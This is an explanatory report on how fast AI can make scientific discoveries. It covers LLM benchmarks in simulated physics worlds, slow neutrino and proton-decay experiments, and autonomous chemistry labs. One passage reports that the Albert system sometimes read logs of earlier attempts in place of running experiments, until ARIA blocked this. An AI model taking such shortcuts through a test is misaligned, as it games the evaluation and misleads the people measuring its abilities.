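*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lets language models run their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In some of these worlds, gravity fades unusually quickly or slowly with distance. In others, invisible masses pull on the visible ones, or everything drifts in one direction.

In each round, the model chooses where to release test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them. The simulator returns the measurements with 5% random noise. The model can also propose a formula and have a program fit its constants to the data. After at most 16 rounds, it submits a program that predicts motion and an explanation in words. To pass, the program must predict new trajectories accurately and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model grades the explanation against a rubric written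 by experts.

One world contains a fixed particle that acts on a movable one with a force proportional to 1/distance. The strength of the force varies with time as cos(πt/2), so attraction turns into repulsion and back again every four units of time. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, solved this world in one session:

1. It released particles from various places and noticed that their velocities swung back and forth.
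2. It measured over much longer times, to find the rhythm.
3. It concluded that the force itself changed with time, and asked for a fit to check this.
4. The fit agreed, and it submitted the right law with twelve rounds unused.

In another session, the same model began the same way but guessed from its first results that the force was a steady 1/distance attraction. It then measured at very short times. When its request for a fit failed because of a technical error, it measured at even shorter times. After five rounds, it confidently submitted the wrong law.

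The model's later measurements could hardly have revealed its mistake. A tenth of a time unit after the start, cos(πt/2) is still 0.988, so the changing force differs from a steady one by about 1%, which the noise would hide. Repeating such measurements would have taught the model almost nothing about the oscillation. It could have found the mistake by tracking a particle for two time units, by which point the force pushes instead of pulling, but it did not.

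The table shows the share of worlds that each model passed.

| Model | One attempt | At least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Four other models | 0% | 0% |

The best model passed half of the worlds only if one success in five attempts counts as a pass. A scientist with five conflicting theories would still have to find out which one was right, although further measurements could often settle that. This ability can appear quickly. In the table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed more than twenty times as often as GPT-5.4 on a single attempt.

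To measure how much the choice of experiments mattered, Wiemann and colleagues also ran sessions in which a program placed the particles at random. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the experiments themselves, while the open-source models did about equally well either way. Opus 4.7 kept improving as the number of rounds it was allowed rose from two to sixteen. GPT-5.5 was ahead of Opus 4.7 up to eight rounds, but its explanations stopped improving after four, while its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a formula early and then adjust the constants. Similarly, the orbit network predicted well without the right law.

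On the team's eleven public worlds, the two leading models missed the accuracy target in 50 of 110 runs. The team had Opus 4.7 classify the causes, which is a weakness because some of the failures were its own. In 15 runs, the model never considered the right kind of law. In nine, eight of them by Opus 4.7, the model's experiments could not distinguish its favored hypothesis from the rivals. By a separate count, the model had the right idea but wrote the wrong code in 16 of the 50 runs, so about a third of the failures were not really failures of discovery.

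In the world with ten invisible masses, both models failed in every run, and neither ever proposed that such masses existed. Both can explain dark matter, a standard topic in astronomy, but they did not apply the idea here. They could probably have found evidence of the masses too, since a particle released near one would veer towards it.

These worlds are much easier to experiment in than a laboratory. They contain at most 35 particles, the errors are random rather than systematic, and a round takes almost no time. The benchmark therefore measures how many rounds a model needs, but not how long a real round would take.

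### Noticing without being told

Models in DiscoverPhysics know that there is a law to find, but those in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are not told this. The paper's framework, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes and tells it only to explore freely and report what it learns. The model can push, throw and carry objects, and build tools such as pendulums and scales. One room obeys ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one law changed. In one of these, for example, heavy objects fall more slowly than light ones.

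Twelve models each explored every room three times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only model to both find the altered law and support it with adequate experiments, which it did in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also named the right law in 7 of 42 runs, but it scored zero because the judge found the evidence inadequate in every report it wrote. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, so it may have favored reports written in a familiar style. Still, 36% of the reports on the ordinary room announced a law that did not exist or gave an explanation that the evidence did not support. One model decided that a gray tile had low friction because a ball rolled further on it after a push, but the ball had already been moving before the push.

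GPT-6 Astra was more careful. In one room a red ball and a blue ball collided and changed colors, then changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colors, or each collision turned red to blue and blue to red. Both explanations predict the same result whenever a red ball meets a blue one, so repeating that collision couldn't distinguish them. The model instead made two red balls collide. The flipping rule predicted that both would turn blue, but they stayed red, as the swapping rule predicted.

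In another room, a hidden force drove a red ball north, but any push or throw switched the force off for ten time units. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving again by itself, dropped the test it had planned, and worked out the rule. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra. When they told it that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs instead of 7, and used 31 turns on average instead of 39. Without the ability to build tools, it succeeded in only 2. With so few runs, chance could explain part of either difference, though both are in the expected direction. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help. The model succeeded in 6 runs and still stopped after about 40 turns, sometimes with questions unresolved. It could have run more experiments without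 penalty but did not, so this limit is clearly in the model.

GPT-6 Astra also succeeded only on fairly simple rules. When an AI designer made three harder rooms by changing or combining laws from the original rooms, the model found parts of the new laws but never a complete one.

### How quickly the models improve

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), by staff at the British research funding agency ARIA, describes tests of a system called Albert. Albert uses a language model in separate roles to propose hypotheses, choose between them and run the experiments. ARIA gave it up to 24 hours in each of five invented worlds, which covered chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules.

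Newer models scored much higher, with the largest gains in the six months before June 2026. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. ARIA counted only the best of three runs and did not deduct points for false rules, which somewhat inflates the scores. The older models were scored the same way, so this does not explain the rise.

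In early runs, Albert sometimes read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. ARIA had to block this to keep the test fair, although reading the logs would have been sensible if the only goal were to find the answer.

In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) improved results without changing the model. After each batch of sessions, a language model wrote down which strategies had worked and which mistakes kept recurring, and later sessions began with these notes. The notes raised Claude Sonnet 5's explanation score from 0.52 to 0.85 in the oscillating-force world of DiscoverPhysics, and from 0.58 to 0.92 in another world. But the notes came from earlier sessions in the same worlds, so they may have contained part of the answer as well as general lessons about experimenting.

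The same team's physics puzzles are better evidence of how far reasoning can replace trial and error. The model has to place a ball so that it sets off a chain of collisions, for instance by dropping it on a catapult that flings another ball into a basket. The physics is ordinary, but in some places a tiny change in where the first ball drops sends the other somewhere very different. On the two hardest puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved nothing without notes or experiments. It solved 19% with notes from earlier sessions, and 45% with notes and longer reasoning. When it could also test its answers and learn only whether each had worked, it solved 90%.

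A model that could calculate collisions precisely enough would not have needed those trials, because the description of the scene already determines the result. With a real catapult, the limit would be partly in the data and not only in the model, because nobody knows the exact position, weight and friction of every part, and small uncertainties grow quickly in a chaotic system.

### Choosing the experiment that tells the most

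*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) combines a language model with a long-established statistical method for choosing experiments. Murphy starts from the problem that passive observations usually fit several hidden mechanisms equally well, so an investigator has to disturb the system to tell them apart. Because experiments are expensive, he aims to use as few as possible.

His program keeps a list of candidate formulas, each with a probability. Before every experiment it looks for the one with the largest expected information gain:

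expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after seeing the result

In practice, the program searches for the conditions under which the predictions of the probable candidates differ most. It runs an experiment under those conditions, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats. If none of the candidates fits the results, it prompts the language model for new ones.

Choosing the right experiment can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a reaction's rate is proportional to the concentration C of an ingredient, with a rate of 10C, or levels off as C increases, with a rate of C/(0.1 + C). At a concentration of 0.001, the predicted rates are 0.0100 and 0.0099. If measurements have random errors of 5%, each one provides about 0.03 bits of evidence on average, so the chemist needs about 35 of them to get one bit. At a concentration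 of 1, the predicted rates are 10 and 0.91, so one measurement is enough to tell which is right.

Murphy tested the program on simulated chemical reactions, allowing it 25 experiments, and on virtual diabetes patients and virtual nerve cells, allowing it 6 and 10. It generally predicted the results of new experiments better than other methods given the same number. In one reaction that combined three mechanisms, it had the right formula after 15 experiments, apart from a few unnecessary factors, while a rival program that evolves formulas by trial and error had an equation that raised temperature to the power of 25.8. In another reaction, Murphy's program chose the wrong formula and the rival predicted better. Murphy's program also started with a list of nine standard reaction mechanisms, and the test reactions were built from such mechanisms and their combinations, so it avoided some experiments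 because chemists had already done them.

The program reduces the number of experiments needed, but not necessarily the number of rounds, because it chooses each experiment after seeing the result of the previous one. In chemistry, it took 22 successive rounds after three initial measurements.

### Could a language model find general relativity?

Most of the invented laws are variations on known ones, so success with them does not show that a language model could make a discovery like Einstein's. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that current language models could not. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions), induction (finding general patterns in many examples) and abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). He thinks AI is good at induction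 and rapidly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for the kind of abduction that produces new basic principles.

Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and might even find the mistake that held Einstein up for two years. It could also notice that Newton's gravity conflicted with the theory of light. But he thinks it could not come up with the assumption that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Newton's theory fitted nearly every measurement, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Einstein found the idea by imagining what someone would feel while falling from a roof, and language models have no physical experience to draw on. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes letting AI experiment inside realistic simulated worlds.

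Some of this was out of date by October 2026. GPT-6 Astra saw a ball start moving by itself and guessed that a hidden force had been paused. It was inventing an explanation for a surprise, which is what Zahavy means by abduction. The jump was very small compared with Einstein's, but it counts against the claim that language models are structurally incapable of making one. Zahavy also cites the orbit network as evidence that such systems find flawed models of the world, but Liu and colleagues have since shown that much of its failure came from design choices that people can change.

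Zahavy's concession about Newton and light weakens his argument further. A conflict between two well-tested theories is a good reason to look for a new one, even when no measurement is wrong. It is also unclear how much a simulated world would help. In Newton's theory, falling objects already behave the same way in an accelerating box as they do under uniform gravity, so a simulator built on that theory would show an AI what Einstein imagined. It would not supply his next step, which was to make this equivalence a basic principle. Zahavy may still be right that this step is the hardest. In DiscoverPhysics, models failed most often because they did not think of the right kind of law.

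In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a direct test of whether AI can discover physical laws. His "Einstein test" would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and check whether it arrives at general relativity. In a more detailed version, experts choose a past breakthrough after the developers have submitted their system. They then train the system only on earlier knowledge and give it the problem that scientists faced at the time. The system may request experiments, and the experts supply any results that people could have obtained then.

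The test would be hard to run fairly. A single document from after the cut-off date could give away the answer if it got into the training data. The problem statement could also give away too much, because part of Einstein's achievement was seeing that gravity needed a new theory. Even a short clue seems to have helped GPT-6 Astra in the glass rooms. Several models trained only on old text already exist, with cut-off dates of 1900, 1913 and 1930, but far less text survives from before 1911 than today's best models train on. If such a model failed, it would be unclear whether language models cannot make the jump or this one was trained on too little text.

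A success would be easier to interpret. The main facts Einstein relied on were on record by 1911, so a model that found general relativity from them would show that the limit had been reasoning, not data. It would show much less about how fast an AI could make such discoveries, because the experts could answer a query about how far the Sun bends starlight immediately with the 1919 measurement, whereas Einstein had to wait for an eclipse.

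## New physics from rare events: neutrino detectors and proton decay

A round of experiments takes almost no time in the simulated worlds of DiscoverPhysics, but real experiments that look for laws beyond the known ones are slow. The Standard Model, the current theory of particles, fits almost every measurement anyone has made, so physicists have to look for very small deviations from it or for events that happen very rarely, if at all. This usually means building a huge detector underground, where rock blocks most cosmic rays, and then waiting.

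### Ten years of building, two months of data

Neutrinos are extremely light particles that pass through most matter without hitting anything. They come in three types (electron, muon and tau) and change from one type to another as they travel, which implies that there are three different neutrino masses. Two of the masses are close together, but physicists don't yet know whether the third is larger than both (the normal ordering) or smaller than both (the inverted ordering).

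The Jiangmen Underground Neutrino Observatory (JUNO) in southern China should find out. Its detector is a sphere 35 metres across that holds 20,000 tons of a liquid that glows when charged particles pass through it. Two nuclear power plants 52.5 km away produce electron antineutrinos, the antimatter counterparts of electron neutrinos. When an antineutrino hits a proton in the liquid, it creates a positron and a neutron. The positron causes a flash at once, and the neutron causes another about 200 microseconds later. This double flash distinguishes antineutrinos from most other events, and the brightness of the first flash gives the antineutrino's energy.

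The chance that an antineutrino is still of the electron type when it arrives varies with its energy, in a slow wave with fast ripples on top. The exact pattern of the ripples depends on the mass ordering. The designers used theory to calculate that the difference would be easiest to see at a distance of about 52.5 km. But about two-thirds of the antineutrinos have changed type by then, and JUNO cannot detect those, so it has to be enormous to detect even 34 a day.

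Work on the technology began in 2009 and the project won approval in 2013, according to Geekweek's *Chiński detektor JUNO wykrył coś dziwnego 700 metrów pod ziemią*, a Polish news report. *First measurement of reactor neutrino oscillations at JUNO* (Abusleme, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports that construction started in 2015. Filling the detector took from December 2024 to August 2025, because the team first filled it with pure water and then gradually replaced the water with the purified liquid. The paper also reports 69 days of observation for the first result, 59.1 of which yielded usable data.

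In that time JUNO recorded 2,379 candidate antineutrinos. That was enough to measure two of the numbers that govern how neutrinos change type, with 1.6 times the precision of all earlier experiments combined. The uncertainty in one number, which describes the gap between the two closest neutrino masses, fell from 2.5% to 1.55%.

Construction thus took more than fifty times as long as the observation. But this comparison understates the observation time JUNO needs for its main result, because the early result only refined two known numbers. The mass ordering is much harder to determine, and TASS's *Установка JUNO помогла повысить в 1,6 раза точность замеров свойств нейтрино* reported in June 2026 that the physicists expected an answer within about six years. If they are right, the main result will have taken about 16 years of preparation and six of observation.

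### Why precision comes slowly

Events such as antineutrino hits arrive at random. If a detector should record 100 of them in a month, the actual number will typically differ from 100 by about 10, the square root of 100. If it should record 10,000, the typical difference is about 100. That is a larger number but a smaller share, 1% instead of 10%, because chance excesses and shortfalls partly cancel. In general,

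relative random error ≈ 1 / √(number of events)

so halving the error takes four times as much data. JUNO would need 100 times its first dataset to make its random errors ten times smaller, which means about 16 years of usable data.

The same rule applies to single flashes. JUNO's sensors register about 1,785 units of light for each million electronvolts of energy, so the random error at one million electronvolts is at least 2.4%. The designers needed an error of 3% or less to see the ripples, so they covered 78% of the surface around the liquid with sensors.

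Physicists measure the strength of a result by how many standard deviations, or sigma, it lies from what they would expect without any new effect. By convention, they claim a discovery only at five sigma. Chance alone would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 million tries. A three-sigma excess, which they usually call evidence, would occur by chance about once in 740 tries. The threshold for discovery is high partly because physicists look in so many places that some three-sigma flukes are bound to turn up.

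Suppose known processes produce 100 events a year in a detector, and a new process would add 10. After one year the excess is 10 events and the typical random variation is also 10, so the excess is one sigma. The excess grows in proportion to time, but the variation grows only with the square root of time, so reaching five sigma takes 25 years. A detector 25 times larger would reach five sigma in one year.

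Systematic error can stop this progress. If the physicists know the rate of ordinary events only to within 5%, then after 25 years they expect 2,500 of them, give or take 125. The excess of 250 is only twice that uncertainty, and waiting longer does not change the ratio, just as more data did not help with the distorting lens in the falling-apple calculation.

JUNO may soon reach a limit of this kind. Adam, Ahola and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO*, report an indication of the mass ordering. According to *Evidence for Normal Neutrino Ordering with Combined Atmospheric Neutrino Experiments* (2026), the update uses 207 days of data and favors the normal ordering at 2.1 sigma when combined with other experiments. The data fit that ordering about 11 times better than the other, or about 3.5 bits of evidence.

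JUNO would reach five sigma with a little over three years of data if the square-root rule were all that mattered. But much of the present evidence comes from comparing the mass gap measured by reactor experiments with the one measured by accelerator experiments. The two agree well only if one assumes the right ordering. *Where does the neutrino Mass Ordering preference come from?* (2026) calculates that even a perfect reactor measurement could not take this comparison beyond 2.9 sigma, because the accelerator measurements would still be imprecise. To get further, physicists need better accelerator data or enough JUNO events to determine the ordering directly from the ripples in JUNO's energy spectrum.

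### Waiting for a proton to decay

In the Standard Model, protons effectively last forever. Grand unified theories, which treat three of the four basic forces as aspects of a single force, generally predict that protons eventually decay. The forces would merge only at energies nearly a trillion times higher than the largest accelerator reaches, so physicists cannot test these theories by colliding particles. Instead, they can watch a very large number of protons to see whether any decay.

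Super-Kamiokande has looked for proton decay since 1996, in a tank of 50,000 tons of pure water about 1,000 metres under a mountain in Japan. In the decay that many theories favor, a proton turns into a positron and a neutral pion, and the pion immediately becomes two gamma rays. The positron and gamma rays produce rings of light on the tank's walls, which more than 11,000 sensors record. A real decay should show a total mass close to the proton's and little overall momentum.

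For any observing time much shorter than the lifetime,

expected decays = number of protons × observing time / lifetime

A water molecule contains ten protons, so 1,000 tons of water contain about 3.3 × 10³². Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0*, analyzed 450 kiloton-years of data (the equivalent of watching 450,000 tons for a year), or 1.5 × 10³⁵ proton-years. They found no sign of this decay and concluded that the lifetime for it is at least 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, more than a trillion trillion times the age of the universe. With a lifetime exactly that long, the formula gives

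1.5 × 10³⁵ / 2.4 × 10³⁴ ≈ 6.3 decays

The analysis recognizes about 37% of decays, which leaves 2.3. If the average is 2.3, the chance of seeing none is e⁻²·³, or about 10%. Lifetimes shorter than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years would make an empty result even less likely, so the team could exclude them with 90% confidence. (Their own calculation also allows for background events and for uncertainty in the efficiency.)

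No term in the formula depends on the observer's intelligence. Physicists know of no way to shorten the proton's lifetime, so they can only watch for longer or watch more protons. Super-Kamiokande's successor, Hyper-Kamiokande, will monitor 188,000 tons of water instead of 27,000. The table shows how many decays each would detect on average in 20 years if both recognized 37% of those that occurred.

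| Proton lifetime (years) | Super-Kamiokande | Hyper-Kamiokande |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10³⁴ | 2.8 | 20 |
| 10³⁵ | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| 10³⁶ | 0.07 | 0.5 |

So far, the search has improved faster than the square-root rule would suggest. In *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0*, Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues used 25.5 kiloton-years of data to set an early limit of 1.6 × 10³³ years. The data has since grown about 18-fold and the limit 15-fold. The limit grows nearly in proportion to the data when there is almost no background to obscure a signal, and Takenaka and colleagues expected only 0.59 false candidates in their whole dataset. Hyper-Kamiokande will lose some of this advantage because, at the same background rate, it would collect about five false candidates in 20 years, and would detect only about five real decays in that time if the lifetime were 10³⁵ years.

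### What better intelligence could save

Stored data contain more than the first analysis extracts. Super-Kamiokande's physicists used to ignore events within two metres of the detector wall, where particles are harder to identify. Takenaka and colleagues improved the software enough to move this boundary to one metre. This added 78 kiloton-years of data that nobody had searched for proton decay, and made the search about 12% more sensitive, roughly the same gain as running the detector for two more years.

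Machine learning has helped to reduce the background of events that can be mistaken for proton decay. Interactions of neutrinos from the atmosphere can look like proton decays, but they often release neutrons, which proton decays seldom do. When a hydrogen nucleus captures a neutron, it gives off a faint flash. The team trained a neural network on simulated events and recorded sensor noise to pick out these flashes. The network finds only about a quarter of the neutrons, but *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2016) reports that tagging neutrons cut the background rate to almost half. The method also relied on electronics that the team installed in 2008, so earlier data did not benefit.

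Physicists can also use old data to test new theories. After a theoretical study suggested that protons might decay into a positron and two pions about as often as into a positron and one pion, physicists searched the existing records. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) reports one candidate event for each of the two decays in its title, about what background would produce, and limits more than ten times better than the previous ones. An AI could presumably run hundreds of such searches in the time people need for one.

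But better analysis can improve the sensitivity of Super-Kamiokande's search only so far. A perfect analysis that used all of the roughly 32,000 tons of water inside the ring of sensors and recognized every decay would be about three times as sensitive as that of Takenaka and colleagues. Even this estimate is too high, since an oxygen nucleus sometimes absorbs the pion before it can escape. No analysis of Super-Kamiokande's data can find a decay that didn't happen there, but Hyper-Kamiokande will monitor seven times as much water, which gives it more chances to record one.

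Better design probably offers more. Abe, Adrich and colleagues (2025), in *The Hyper-Kamiokande experiment*, say that the new light sensors are twice as efficient as the old ones. Hyper-Kamiokande will also use a beam from an accelerator 295 km away to test whether neutrinos and antineutrinos change type differently. Systematic error will become the main problem for this measurement after about five years. Abe and colleagues expect that after ten years they could discover a difference for 60% of the possible values of the quantity that controls it. Using better detectors near the source of the beam to reduce one systematic error from 4% to 2.7% would raise this to almost 75%, which is more than running for longer would add. Thinking of that improvement before construction would save years.

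Faster construction would help too. The project began in February 2020 and excavation ended in July 2025, according to Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) in *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern*. The crews drilled, blasted, removed the rubble and reinforced the rock, advancing three or four metres at a time. They already did many jobs in parallel, and they blasted during shift changes so that nobody had to stop work and wait. When the rock above one tunnel turned out worse than expected, they had to change the excavation sequence. Observations should begin in 2028, according to Japan Today's *5 sent to hospital after pipe rupture at particle observatory in Japan*, a year later than previously planned. If an AI halved the eight years of construction, a project with 20 years of observation would take 24 years instead of 28.

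A superintelligence could gather data much faster by building more detectors. The amount of data depends on the number of protons multiplied by the observing time, so ten Hyper-Kamiokandes would gather as much in two years as one would in 20. A superintelligence with a large robotic workforce might build them, but its advantage would then come from the workforce. It would have to excavate about three million cubic metres of rock for the main caverns alone and install 200,000 large light sensors.

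### Would the answers be useful?

Nobody has proposed a technology that depends on whether the neutrino mass ordering is normal or inverted. When assembly of the detector for DUNE, an American neutrino experiment, began in November 2026, its host laboratory said the project could "potentially open the door to new technological advances" but did not name any (Fermilab's *Construction begins on massive underground neutrino experiment* (2026)).

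Proton decay would turn most of a proton's mass into energy, but it would happen too rarely to be useful unless someone could speed it up. Even at the shortest lifetime not yet ruled out, the 188,000 tons of water in Hyper-Kamiokande would release about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules a year, much less than the kinetic energy of a flying mosquito. In some grand unified theories, hypothetical particles called magnetic monopoles would speed up the decay by making protons decay on contact. Nobody has found one, so an AI would have to find or make them before it could use them.

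Nuclear fission shows that new physics can matter quickly. Chemists in Berlin discovered it in December 1938 with equipment that fitted on a table, and the United States exploded an atomic bomb in July 1945. Fission became a weapon so quickly because each split nucleus releases neutrons that can split others. An effect that strong is also easy to detect, and physicists have already searched thoroughly for strong effects under ordinary conditions. They may have missed some, particularly in complicated materials, but an AI would look for those with small, fast experiments and would learn little about them from an underground water detector.

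## Chemistry by robot: autonomous laboratories

Chemistry experiments are usually small and quick compared with neutrino experiments, and robots can do much of the work. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. How much this speeds up learning depends on how well the software chooses experiments, how long the reactions take, and whether the software interprets the results correctly.

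### The A-Lab and its 41 compounds

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders by mixing simpler powders and heating them. Its developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (*Nature*, 2023) that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

The researchers took their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated properties. They looked for compounds that were predicted to be stable, or very nearly so, but were missing from the main database of known crystal structures. They then removed any that were toxic, radioactive or likely to react with air, and any whose ingredients were hard to get.

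For each target, a model trained on more than 33,000 published procedures identified similar known compounds and generated up to five sets of ingredients. A second model predicted a suitable temperature. Robots mixed the powders, held them at that temperature for four hours in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. A neural network compared each pattern with simulated ones to identify the compounds present, and a second program checked the match. If the target made up less than half of the product, a planning program generated a different recipe, using the laboratory's earlier results on which ingredients react with each other.

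Most of the successes relied on prior knowledge. Recipes modeled on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds that the team still counts as successes, and the planning program added the other six. But just 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target, so the lab still needed experiments to find out which ones worked.

### Were the compounds new?

Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and other chemists examined the published X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports at least one error in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team then listed as full successes. In 18 cases, the calculated pattern matched the measured one too poorly to count as evidence. In 24, the predicted structure had two kinds of atom in a regular order, but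 the data showed no sign of that order, and chemists already knew a compound with the same atoms in random order. Three of the compounds were already in the database of known structures.

One of the supposedly new compounds contained lead, tin and antimony. It closely resembles Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of the compound have nearly identical X-ray patterns. Scanning the sample again would not have solved this identifiability problem.

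In another case, a compound of magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen, the scan could distinguish the two versions. The predicted order would raise one peak to 59% of the height of the tallest, compared with 33% in the known disordered compound. The measured peak was much lower than predicted, which was evidence against the new compound, but the software still reported it.

The A-Lab's developers responded in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, January 2026), explaining that by "new" they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. They checked the patterns again by hand, confirmed 36 of the compounds and found four inconclusive. They also dropped one target because it had been in the training data. The official result is now 36 out of 57.

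The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success, so its figures are evidence that the robots usually made something close to what the researchers asked for. The critics were right about novelty. The experiments took 17 days, and the correction came nearly 26 months after the paper. Faster robots would not have helped, because the weak step was the automated interpretation.

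### Choosing the next test

Many autonomous laboratories choose their experiments by Bayesian optimization. Suppose a chemist wants to know which of five furnace temperatures gives the highest yield, meaning the share of the ingredients that becomes the desired product. Before testing, she expects about 40% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. She also assumes that yields at temperatures 100 °C apart have a correlation of 0.6, those 200 °C apart 0.6², and so on. She tests the two extremes and gets 20% at 600 °C and 50% at 1,000 °C.

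1. **Fit a model.** From these assumptions and results, a program calculates a predicted yield and an uncertainty for each untested temperature.
2. **Choose the next test.** A common rule is to add the uncertainty to the prediction and pick the highest total. Here that is 900 °C, at 43 + 16 = 59.
3. **Update.** The test at 900 °C gives 65%, and the program recalculates the other predictions.

| Temperature | After two tests | After three tests |
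|---|---|---|
| 600 °C | 20% (measured) | 20% (measured) |
| 700 °C | 30 ± 16% | 35 ± 15% |
| 800 °C | 37 ± 18% | 49 ± 15% |
| 900 °C | 43 ± 16% | 65% (measured) |
| 1,000 °C | 50% (measured) | 50% (measured) |

The good result at 900 °C makes 800 °C look better too, so 800 °C is the obvious next test. If the chemist stops instead, she saves a test but accepts about a one in seven chance that 800 °C would have yielded more than 65%. The rule differs from the one in Murphy's program, which looked for the experiment that would reveal most about the underlying law. A chemist who only wanted to learn the shape of the curve would have tested 800 °C first, because its yield was the most uncertain.

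### How many tests this saves

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that measured the benefit of such methods. It uses the acceleration factor, the number of tests a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the new method needs. The median was 6 and the range was 1.3 to 100. The factor tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust.

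Most of these studies compared their method with random choice, which is easy to beat. Of the 33 factors in the review, 26 came from simulations or from replaying old measurements, and seven came from new experiments. The advantage over people is smaller. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, Bayesian optimization needed ten tests and experts needed 13 or 14. In a harder problem with ten variables, 50 expert chemists got yields 15% higher than the program in their first five tests, presumably because they knew some chemistry. The program had overtaken them by the fifteenth test and found the best conditions within 50, which none of the chemists did.

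The advantage over random choice is usually greatest after 10 to 20 tests per variable. Random choice then slowly catches up, since it eventually tries almost everything. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) gives typical figures for a longer search. After 100 steps, its two best strategies would be expected to find values 1.8 and 2 times as high as random sampling would.

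A method that needs one-sixth as many tests can still take longer. A laboratory with room for 60 samples could run 60 random tests in one round, while ten tests chosen one after another would take ten rounds. Bayesian optimization saves the most time when tests have to run one by one anyway, or when the program can choose a whole batch at once.

### GPT-5 and 30,000 protein mixtures

In an experiment OpenAI published in February 2026, a language model chose batches of tests for the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, with the aim of making cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins without growing living cells, by mixing DNA with an extract containing the cells' protein-making machinery, plus salts, energy sources and other ingredients.

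Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of up to 78 different mixtures. Robots in Boston filled the plates, incubated them for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the test protein glowed. The paper reports 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 on 580. Both report that the cost of making the protein fell by 40% from the previous record. It fell from $698 to $422 per gram, and the best mixture made 27% more protein per litre.

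GPT-5 was only partly responsible for this result. Early in the first round, repeated tests of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, and Ginkgo's staff had to change several solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for data analysis and the paper that reported the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but because these changes came all at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. GPT-5's own knowledge did help, because it had proposed several of the ingredients behind the previous record before it saw that paper.

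OpenAI adds that the team tested only one protein. The experiment is also a poor example of sample efficiency, because GPT-5 had tens of thousands of results to learn from.

### A new reaction in a month

In the Ginkgo experiment, people set the goal. In October 2026, Google and the company Molecule.one let AI choose the research idea as well. They connected Google's Gemini 4 Argon model to Maria, Molecule.one's system for planning and running chemistry experiments, and asked for a valuable new reaction in which every step takes place in a single container. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese news report, gives the dates:

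- **October 2:** The project began. Within three days, the AI had proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule in order to join two common building blocks of drugs.
- **October 12:** Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and human chemists adjusted the plan.
- **October 14:** The robots started work. Six days later, Maria finished analyzing the results.
- **November 1:** The team had confirmed that the reaction worked on a wide range of starting materials.

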